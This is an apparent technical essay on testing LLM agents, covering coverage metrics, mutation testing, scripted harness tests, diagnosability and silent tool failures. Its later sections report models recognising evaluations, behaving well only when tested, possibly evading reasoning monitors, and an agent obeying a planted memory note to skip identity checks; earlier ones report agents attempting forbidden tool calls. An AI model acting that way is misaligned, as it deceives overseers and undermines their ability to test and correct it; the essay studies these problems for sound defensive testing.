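### What coverage counts

Running the same easy refund a thousand times does not test how the agent handles retries. Coverage measures how much of the model, or of the agent's tools, the tests have exercised.

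State coverage is the share of the model's states that at least one test visits, and transition coverage is the share of its transitions. Transition coverage is stricter. In the refund model, a run that ends in a payment and another that ends in a rejection together visit all four states, but neither includes the retry from "rejected" back to "pending".

Hidden events make even this count uncertain. A cautious tester therefore counts a hidden transition as covered only if every sequence of events that could explain the trace includes it, or if the test environment itself produced the event.

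AgentAssay has five measures of coverage, which don't require a full state machine:

| What the measure covers | Calculation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | tools called, divided by tools available | one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones |
| Decision paths | different sequences of actions and tools, divided by an estimate of how many exist | the estimate moves as testing continues |
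| States | 1 − e^(−N/λ), where N is the number of different simplified states seen | the result depends on the chosen constant λ |
| Boundary values | extreme input values tried, divided by all those listed | text inputs have no obvious extremes |
| Language models | models tested, divided by models the agent should support | one shallow test per model is enough |

The estimate for decision paths comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If the tests have produced d different paths, of which f₁ occurred once and f₂ twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). With 12 paths, six seen once and two seen twice, the estimated total is 21 and coverage is 12/21, or 57%. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to about 25 and coverage falls to 51%, even though the suite has improved by finding another path.

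None of the five measures covers whether the tests tempted the agent to do something forbidden. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) includes this. It studies ten systems in which several agents share the work, all built with OpenAI's Agents SDK. In one, a reception agent passes airline customers to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seats. The question-answering agent must not call the seat-changing tool.

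They drew each system as a graph with three kinds of edge: a tool an agent may use, a tool it must not use, and a handoff from one agent to another. For each edge, a language model wrote a customer message meant to trigger it. If the trace didn't show the intended step, the model received a description of what had happened and tried again, up to five attempts in all.

| Edge | Number in the ten systems | Triggered |
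|---|---|---|
| Permitted tool | 65 | 45 (69%) |
| Handoff | 41 | 31 (76%) |
| Forbidden tool | 248 | 23 (9%) |

For permitted tools and handoffs, a high figure means good coverage, but for forbidden tools, each success means an agent attempted a call it should never make. The other 225 cases are hard to interpret. An agent may have received the message and not attempted the forbidden call, or the message may have gone to a different agent. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's definition of coverage requires explicit evidence that a test reached the restriction, such as a refusal or a blocked call, but their count includes only attempted calls, so it doesn't separate these possibilities.

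Five attempts are also too few to rule out a high violation rate. Even five independent attempts without a violation would be compatible with a rate of 45%, and these attempts were not independent, because each built on the last. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, and each evaluation took place only once.

Testers can still use the missed edges to decide where to look. Most were behind several handoffs or between agents with overlapping roles. In one system, 11 of 24 permitted edges went untested, many because the harness couldn't call them as ordinary tools. In a second system, an agent that was supposed to pass Spanish speakers to another agent kept answering them itself. It made the handoff on the fourth attempt, when the customer asked for either a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish. That test covers the edge, but it doesn't show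 that the agent would make the handoff for a customer who didn't suggest it.

### Reaching a fault without noticing it

For a test to find a fault, a run has to reach the faulty step, the fault has to change something, and the oracle has to check what changed. Coverage measures only whether the run reached the step. Suppose the agent correctly waits for a rejection before retrying a $40 refund, but enters $45 on the retry. A test that checks only whether issue_refund was called after a rejection covers the retry transition and passes despite the wrong amount.

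Kahani and Bagherzadeh, for example, made two tools return errors or garbled data and required only that the agent call the tool, avoid crashing, give a substantial reply and not show the customer the raw error. All four tests passed, but when the data was garbled, the agent sometimes made up plausible content in its reply. The tests covered the tool completely but could not detect the made-up content.

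### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. The tester makes copies of the system, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the suite on them. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite detects, usually excluding those that behave the same as the original.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied this to the same ten systems. They used fourteen kinds of change:

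- for handoffs: remove one, redirect it, reverse it, or add a false one;
- for tools: remove an agent's access, redirect it to another tool, make a tool fail, or rename it;
- for restrictions: turn a forbidden tool into a permitted one, forbid a permitted one, or delete the restriction;
- for agents: remove one, swap the instructions of two, or delete an agent's instructions.

This produced 1,084 mutants, and the experiment took 29,601 runs. Each test ran three times on a mutant and counted as detecting it if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied three separate criteria for a difference. Under the coordination criterion, a run differs if the set of tools, handoffs or blocked calls changes. Under the outcome criterion, it differs if the order of steps or the completion of the task changes. Under the safety criterion, the mutant must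 succeed in making a call that the original forbids.

They compared four suites, all drawn from the same pool of 403 tests, one for each agent and edge:

| Suite | Coordination | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tests near the entry agent, like a developer's quick check | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| One or two tests per agent, like a task benchmark | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
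| A random tenth of the tests | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |

The full suite has a perfect score by construction, because the researchers counted only mutants that at least one of its tests could expose. Under the coordination criterion, they counted 983 of the 1,084 mutants. The full suite missed the other 101, some of which may have behaved exactly like the original.

Some suites are also several times larger than others. A random tenth of the tests detected nearly half the mutants, and no comparison used suites of equal size, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing tests by coverage is better than choosing the same number at random. The "task benchmark" is also a stand-in for a real benchmark with its own tasks.

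The safety column is the most useful for testers. Only 177 mutants could make a forbidden call, and the three smaller suites missed 44% to 60% of them. An ordinary customer request seldom leads an agent to call a tool it has no reason to use, so the suite needs tests that deliberately ask for forbidden actions. The oracle must also keep the original rules, because if it reads them from the altered system, it will accept the newly permitted call.

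The smaller suites scored lowest on deleted restrictions, at 19% to 28% under the outcome criterion. But many of those mutants were nearly harmless, because in this setup the tool still couldn't be called after the restriction was deleted. The low scores on deleted instructions, 27% to 38%, are more worrying.

Chance can make a test suite look better than it is. If an agent departs from its usual trace in 20% of runs, a single test using the two-out-of-three rule would falsely report a fault in an unchanged copy about 10% of the time, and at least one of nine tests would do so 63% of the time. The total number of runs suggests that this experiment averaged roughly nine tests per mutant. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge the problem but give no rate for such false detections. A tester can measure this rate by including some unchanged copies among the mutants.

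One sign AgentAssay accepts that tests have detected a mutant is a difference in pass rates that is statistically significant and reaches a minimum size. Three runs are too few to show a significant difference, since even a change from three passes to three failures has a p-value of 0.10 on a two-sided Fisher's exact test, above the usual limit of 0.05. But AgentAssay also counts any change of verdict. If an agent is close to the required pass rate, its verdict could change from "pass" to "inconclusive" by chance, and the tests would appear to have detected a mutant.

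### Testing the harness with scripted replies

Some faults can be found without dozens of runs. Much of the harness is ordinary program code that should do the same thing whenever it receives the same reply from the language model, so a tester can replace the model with a script and test that code directly. For example, to check that the shop's harness blocks a refund before the identity check, the script requests one. If the code has no other source of randomness, one run is enough.

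*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services test agents. The teams build a stand-in with the same interface as the language model and give it a list of replies, which can include tool calls. The harness records a trace, and the test compares it with the expected calls and inputs.

One test for a driver-assistance agent starts with scripted agent turns that greet the driver, look up the car's status and report that everything is fine. The driver then asks for winter tyres, and the test switches to the real language model. The test requires a call that looks up the car, a call that lists free appointments and a booking with the right reason. Passing the first check shows only that the harness carried out a scripted call. The booking is evidence about the language model's choice, but a single success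 is weak evidence, as in any test of an agent whose behaviour varies between runs.

Kohl and colleagues report easier diagnosis and faster tests, but they didn't measure the benefit against a project without such tests.

The method is widespread, but the tests are often shallow. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw and OpenHands. It focused on harness code that depends on the language model's output, such as code that reads a tool call and decides whether to run it. On average, the projects' tests executed 44% of the lines in this code. The researchers also planted faults in it and measured the share that the tests caught, known as the mutation score. Scores ranged from 3.58% to 70.94%, with a mean of 33.60%.

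About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test executed, and about 26% were in code that some test executed without detecting the fault. If both figures are shares of all the planted faults, the tests missed more than two in five of the faults in code they executed. Two projects with similar coverage differed in the share of faults their tests detected. Aider's tests executed 54% of the relevant lines and OpenClaw's 57%, but Aider's mutation score was 35% and OpenClaw's was 53%.

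Error handling was among the least thoroughly tested areas. In a sample of 700 decision points, the tests tried every outcome for 38% of those that handle tool calls but only 18% of those that recover from errors, for example by deciding what to do after a refund times out.

The coding agent Kimi Code had the highest score. Its developers wrote reusable tools that generate valid model replies, play out whole sequences of them and imitate the servers the agent talks to. Xiong and colleagues think these tools explain much of the difference in scores, because a made-up reply with a missing field may fail the first check and never reach the code behind it. Malformed replies need their own tests, but a suite with no other tests will leave most of the harness untested.

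They also built a program, HarnessTester, that writes tests with these requirements in mind. It found 122 bugs in the agents' current versions, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 when the paper was submitted. It detected only 43 of 250 older bugs, though the best alternative detected 2.

### When a test suite can be complete

For some machines, a finite test suite can prove that no fault remains. Tsun Chow published the best-known method, the W-method, in 1978. The method requires the specification to be a deterministic state machine with n states, in which every state has a defined response to every input and no two states behave alike. The system under test must also be deterministic and have at most m states, for some known m, and the tester must be able to reset it.

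Each test has three parts:

1. a sequence of inputs that leads to a state and usually takes one transition from there;
2. any sequence of up to m − n further inputs, in case the system has extra states;
3. a sequence from a set called W, which contains enough sequences to tell any two states of the specification apart by their outputs.

The third part is for catching transitions that give the right output but lead to the wrong state. Plain transition coverage can miss these because the mistake appears only later. For the refund agent, "please try again" could belong to W, because the correct response depends on whether a rejection notice has arrived. If the system passes every test built from these parts, it behaves exactly as specified for all input sequences, including untested ones.

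The price is the second part. Take a specification with four states and five inputs. There are at most 21 sequences for the first part (one for each of the 20 transitions, plus the empty sequence) and at most three in W:

| Extra states allowed | Maximum number of tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63 |
| 1 | 378 |
| 2 | 1,953 |
| 3 | 9,828 |
| 5 | 246,078 |

Each extra state that the suite allows for multiplies the number of runs by about five, the number of inputs. But a suite that allows for only two or three extra states may miss the fault in an agent that gives in on the sixth complaint, because counting the first five complaints takes five states that the specification doesn't have.

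A language-model agent doesn't meet the determinism requirement, because the same messages can produce different tool calls. Repeating each of the 63 basic tests 59 times would take 3,717 runs. For any one test, this would give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 5% of runs, but it would not prove the fault absent. Even if its replies were repeatable, the agent could still look nondeterministic to the tester, because it chooses each action from its whole history. Two conversations that lead to the same model state can therefore produce different actions after the same message.

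The agent also has no useful upper limit on its number of states, which is a problem in active automata learning too. Its limited context length makes the number finite, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and room for 100,000 of them, there are about 10^500,000 possible full contexts. With that number as the limit, the W-method would produce a test suite far too large to run.

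The W-method can still work for small parts of the harness. A gate that allows a refund only after an identity check and a confirmation may have just a few states, which its developers can count by reading the source code. With scripted replies as inputs, they can then use the method to prove that the gate behaves as specified, whatever the language model outputs.

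## Failures that leave no mark in the observations

Even a complete W-method suite compares only outputs. If the refund gate opens and closes correctly but its code also erases a customer's delivery address, and no output in the suite depends on that address, the gate passes every test. Agents can fail in the same way, and a better oracle won't catch these failures because they don't affect the outputs it checks.

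### Why no oracle can separate some runs

Let obs(r) be everything the tester records about run r: the messages, the tool calls with their results, and any database fields the tester reads. The oracle's verdict is a function of obs(r). Suppose run a is acceptable and run b is faulty, but obs(a) = obs(b). The oracle must then give both runs the same verdict. If it passes them, it misses the fault in b, and if it fails them, it wrongly rejects a.

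Two runs of the refund agent could differ like this:

| | Run a | Run b |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, tool calls and results | identical | identical |
| Refunded total for order 881 | $40 | $40 |
| Delivery address on Ana's next order, 882 | unchanged | blank |

In run b, a bug in issue_refund blanks the address on order 882. Nobody looks up the order during the test, so a tester who records the conversation, the tool calls and the refunded total gets identical recordings of both runs.

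The proof doesn't depend on how V works, so it applies to a program, a person or the best available language model. Guessing doesn't help either. An oracle that fails such recordings with probability q will wrongly fail run a with probability q and miss the fault in run b with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates add up to 1. The only accurate verdict is "undecided", as it was for the $40 refund runs.

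Conversely, if no faulty run has the same recording as an acceptable one, a correct oracle exists in principle. It fails exactly the recordings that come from faulty runs, though it may be hard to write.

Similarly, if two agents produce every possible recording with the same probability in every test, no number of test runs can tell them apart, even if one behaves badly elsewhere.

### Diagnosability

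Control engineers met this problem in machines with hidden faults, such as a valve that sticks in a heating system. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1995), in *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, turned it into a property that an engineer can check on a model. A discrete-event system moves between states through separate events, some visible and some hidden. Let P(s) be the run s with its hidden events removed. A hidden fault f is diagnosable if there is a number n such that

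for every run s that ends in f, every continuation t with at least n events, and every run w with P(w) = P(st), the run w also contains f.

A fault is diagnosable if the visible events rule out every fault-free explanation within n events of the fault. The blank address would be diagnosable if the courier always reported missing addresses within a few events and the tester saw the reports.

The forbidden retry in the $40 refund runs is not diagnosable from the refunded total, because a tester who keeps seeing $40 may never learn whether the retry was allowed.

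For a model with finitely many states, a program can check whether a fault is diagnosable before anyone runs the agent. The program steps through two copies of the model together, requiring their visible events to match and allowing the fault only in the first copy. If the pair can continue forever after the fault, the fault isn't diagnosable, and the loop the program finds gives two runs that no oracle can tell apart. For a model with 100 states, there are at most 20,000 combinations to check, because there are 10,000 pairs of states and the fault may or may not have already occurred in the first copy.

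Diagnosability depends on the system's design as well as on the tester. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) notes that engineers often design a system's controller separately from its fault detection, and proposes designing the two together. In the shop, the natural place to do this is the harness, which could, for example, require a status lookup before every retry.

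### Invisible, unrecorded, unchecked or rare

Testers can miss a failure for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

| Reason | Example in the refund shop | Would more runs help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare: the failure didn't occur during testing | a double request in one run out of 1,000 | yes | more runs, or steering towards the state |
| Unchecked: the recording contains the evidence, but no rule covers it | the agent reads Ana's other orders for no reason | no | a new rule, which also works on saved traces |
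| Unrecorded: some system held the evidence, but nobody kept it | a tool changes an address and changes it back | no | a log of changes |
| Invisible in principle: no system ever held the evidence | Ana wanted a replacement but never said so | no | somebody has to create the evidence, for instance by asking Ana |

Planted faults can show whether a tester needs another oracle rule or another observation. The tester runs the original and the mutant, which contains the planted fault, with the same scripted language-model replies to remove chance, and compares the two recordings before applying any oracle. If the recordings differ and the suite still passes the mutant, the oracle needs another rule. If they are identical even though the script triggered the fault, changing the oracle won't help, and the tester needs another observation.

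### Backend changes that nothing reads

Blanking the address on order 882 does harm only if somebody later needs to read it. A test can miss that harm when nobody reads the record until after the test ends, as when a courier looks up the address a week later. When Lin and colleagues planted faults to measure AgentEval, they left out faults that couldn't show in the conversation, and many of the omitted faults would be of this kind.

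Comparing copies of the whole database reveals the blank address but misses a change that a later call reversed. Detecting that change requires a log of every write. Both methods are easy to use in a simulation. In a live shop, the copies and logs take up storage, contain personal data that the testers may have no right to keep, and cover only the shop's own systems. The payment provider is unlikely to hand over its logs.

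A simpler observation is a count of the rows that each call changed in each table. Since issue_refund should add only one request, a second changed row is a warning even if the tester never sees its contents. The count can't reveal an incorrect value in the expected row.

### Tools that return wrong data without an error

A silent tool fault is a wrong tool result that looks normal and carries no error message. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public interfaces to research data, such as protein and molecule databases, for these faults. They asked each interface to count the records that matched a filter, but gave the filter a plausible but wrong name. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one such filter and returned the unfiltered count with a normal success code. One molecule database reported 2,921,148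 matches, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225.

The researchers found two other silent faults. Six of the 14 interfaces they could test returned fewer records per page than the query requested, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Eleven of the 15 interfaces had at least one of the three faults.

An agent that receives 2,921,148 can't tell from the reply that the number is wrong. Dip and colleagues therefore built SilentGuard, an addition to the harness that sends extra queries of its own. Its main rule is that matching and non-matching records must add up to the total:

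N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the count that the interface returns. Suppose a catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. If the interface ignores the quality filter, it returns 120 for the samples that passed, 120 for those that didn't and 120 for all of them. Since 120 + 120 is not 120, the rule exposes the fault. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition in the query. If a result fails, it sends the query once more, and if that fails too, it withholds the number. The agent can then try another query or say that it can't determine the count.

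Dip and colleagues tested SilentGuard with seven openly available language models on their own benchmark of 36 counting tasks, in which the catalogue returned only totals. When the catalogue had a fault, agents gave a wrong number in 74.0% of runs without SilentGuard and 1.7% with it. The researchers used these runs and others without faults to calculate what would happen if a quarter of the tasks had a fault. Agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of the tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while agents without it would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. These rates work out to roughly 64 right and 2 wrong answers per 100 tasks with SilentGuard, and 68 right and 22 wrong without it.

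One of their comparisons comes close to a direct test of the indistinguishability argument. The same language model judged every count, but in some runs it also saw the results of the extra queries. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or an order that the harness enforced. The share of wrong answers under faults was:

| What the judge saw | Judge advised the agent | Harness blocked rejected results |
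|---|---|---|
| request and result | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| request, result and extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking was useless without the extra queries because the judge had no basis for a rejection. With them, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but agents that were free to ignore the advice still reported the flagged number in 77.4% of those, so a tester who adds an observation also has to make sure that something acts on it.

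Newer models had the same difficulty. With three versions of GPT-5.6, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers under faults from 70.2% to 0.5%. On nine of the real interfaces, with one wrong filter name in the documentation, the seven open models' wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%. A simple comparison with the interface's published list of filters did just as well (21.0%), so that improvement can't be attributed to the sum rule.

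The sum rule tests whether an interface's answers agree with one another, not whether they are true. Any interface that splits the 120 samples into two groups passes, even if it splits them in the wrong place. Several faults escape for this reason:

- The interface matches only the beginning of a word. A filter for "pass" then also accepts 12 samples marked "pass-with-warning", and the counts are 102, 18 and 120.
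- The interface matches word stems, so it treats related words as the same.
- The interface returns false numbers that all agree. In a test with one built to do this, the full set of checks caught 2.8% of the wrong counts.
- The agent never sends one of the filters, so the interface correctly answers a different question.

After fixing their method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new faults and ran the harness on them without a language model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining errors came from faults the rule couldn't detect. The rule can also raise false alarms. If an interface ignores the word "not", the sum comes out wrong even when the agent's own count was right.

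To find the faults that the sum rule misses, the tester has to read the underlying records or query a second source that doesn't share the fault. Either may be unavailable, and a second source has to be maintained. The sum rule requires about five extra queries for each filtered count, and runs with faults took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2. It also works only where complementary queries exist. If get_order returns $45 for a $40 order, there is no such query, and the tester can find the error only by checking the payment record.

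### Rules and wishes that nobody wrote down

Even with a perfect recording, an oracle can miss a failure if it lacks the rule that the agent broke. When Dip and colleagues replayed 60 queries behind wrong answers on the real interfaces, they found that the sum rule would have caught 8. In 14 the agent had dropped one of the user's two conditions, and in 38 it had asked a different but consistent question, for example by searching for plain words instead of a named field. The tools answered these queries correctly, but the queries did not match the users' requests. The sum rule does not check for this mismatch, which an oracle could have found by comparing each query with the request.

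Other wishes leave no record. Suppose Ana would have preferred a replacement, but the agent offered only a refund and she accepted. Another customer who wanted the money could have had the same conversation. The shop's logs would be the same for both customers, so the tester could find the difference only by asking them.

Simulated customers can't fill this gap, because they have only the wishes that the tester gave them. The shop can ask real customers after the refund, or look for later signs such as a repeat order or a complaint. But few customers answer, and those who do may not be typical. Someone who handles refunds for a living can look for missing rules by reading a random sample of runs that passed. This takes an expert's time, but the tester can also apply each new rule to all the saved traces.

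### A permitted call for a bad reason

Suppose Ana asks for a $40 refund. The agent looks up the order, finds a price of $40, and refunds $40 after she confirms. It may have taken the amount from the order record, as the shop requires, or copied it from Ana's message. Both sources contain the same number, so the trace is the same, and Soteria's rule that the amount must derive from an order lookup can't distinguish the two cases.

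Changing one fact in other runs can distinguish an agent that uses the record from one that copies the customer's message. If the record shows a $40 payment but the customer claims to have paid $45, the first agent refunds $40 or asks about the difference, while the second tries to refund $45. The tester needs a new set of runs for each bad reason they think of, and these runs show what the agent tends to do, not why it made the original call.

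If the supplier releases the language model's written reasoning, the tester has an extra observation. A line such as "The customer says $40, so I'll refund that" would show where the agent got the amount, if the tester could rely on the text. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, OpenAI stated that models of this class could, under adversarial conditions, evade monitors that read their written reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary text, and in its alignment tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. However, the model's safety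 card reports that people can monitor its reasoning substantially less well than that of earlier models. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra than about other companies extending its design until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

A bad reason in an agent's written reasoning is a good lead that the tester can follow up with a changed-fact test, but an acceptable reason, or none at all, shows very little. Testers should also avoid making the written reasoning a condition for passing, since developers who train a model against such a check may only teach it to write more acceptable reasons.

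### Histories that the model merges but the agent doesn't

An agent acts on its whole history, so it may react to details that are lost when the test model merges many conversations into one state.

Suppose the live agent keeps notes between sessions, and one of them reads "Ana is a regular, no need for the code". If all the tests start with an empty memory, an agent that obeys such notes produces the same recordings as one that ignores them, even though it will skip identity checks in real use. The tester can expose the difference by logging the full text that the language model receives at each step and by running some tests with realistic notes. However, the logs are long and full of personal data, and the tester can try only a small fraction of the possible notes.

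Merging states can also hide a fault that occurs in the tests. If the agent fails in 6 of 30 runs where the customer corrected the order number earlier, and in none of 30 runs without a correction, the failure rate for the merged state is 10%. The actual rates may be nearer 20% with a correction and zero without one. Splitting the saved traces by such details takes little work, but somebody has to guess which details matter.

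Even the style of earlier messages can affect a language model. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models judged whether coding sessions came from real use or from a test. All the sessions were real, and each of the six models had produced some of them. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model had produced a session explained about 11% of the variation in the scores, and the effect persisted when the judges replaced up to nine of the last messages with their own. The study measured judgements, not tool calls, so it doesn't show that agents would act differently, but it gives testers another reason to load transcripts from the agent under test rather than another model.

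### When the agent recognises a test

The most troublesome detail of a history is whether it looks like a test. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test can produce the same test recordings as an agent that always behaves well. By the argument about whole agents, no number of those tests can distinguish them.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found signs of such recognition while studying an experimental training run from the development of OpenAI's o3 model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives more detail. Alignment tests check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On these tests, the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while on capability tests it stayed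 at zero. The training at this stage was for capability, used no alignment tests and came before any safety training.

These percentages count only what the model wrote down. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo, asks how far testers can trust the other 80% of runs, in which the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it. He also describes an experiment in which covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks. The effect was clear but partial, possibly because removing the remarks doesn't fully remove the model's underlying recognition of the test.

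Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that in a test tempting the model to falsify records, reasoning about oversight or scoring fell from 54.9% of runs late in capability training to 2.7% in the released o3, and bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about being watched. The researchers say they can't yet tell which.

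Newer measurements suggest that models are getting better at recognising tests. In the main part of their study, Li and colleagues gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 50%. The newest tested model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

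The models show this ability when asked, but they may not think about tests unprompted, or act differently when they do. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about oversight or scoring in only about 0.03% of the model's turns. But such reasoning may not appear in the text. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could detect test recognition in the internal activity of every model they examined, but it appeared only partly in the models' outputs.

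Reading a model's internal activity requires access to the model itself, which customers of commercial suppliers don't have. Anyone can make tests more realistic, but doing so is slow and can backfire. Hobbhahn mentions a test that told OpenAI's o4-mini about its successor. The model treated the successor as made up because it predicted that the next model would be called GPT-5, not the name the testers had chosen, and they had to rebuild the scenario to fit that prediction.

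The most direct evidence is the agent's behaviour in real use. A shop can apply the same rules to its live traces and compare the rates with those from its tests. If the agent retries without a rejection notice in none of 300 test runs but in 9 of 300 comparable live conversations, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. However, the faults affect real customers before anybody finds them, and live traces often lack the backend records that a simulation provides.

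Such a gap doesn't prove that the agent recognised the tests, since real customers also behave differently from simulated ones. The tester can replay the nine live conversations many times in the test environment. If the retries reappear, the simulated customers were probably too easy. If they don't, the agent may be reacting to the test environment, and the tester can add features of the live system one at a time until they do.
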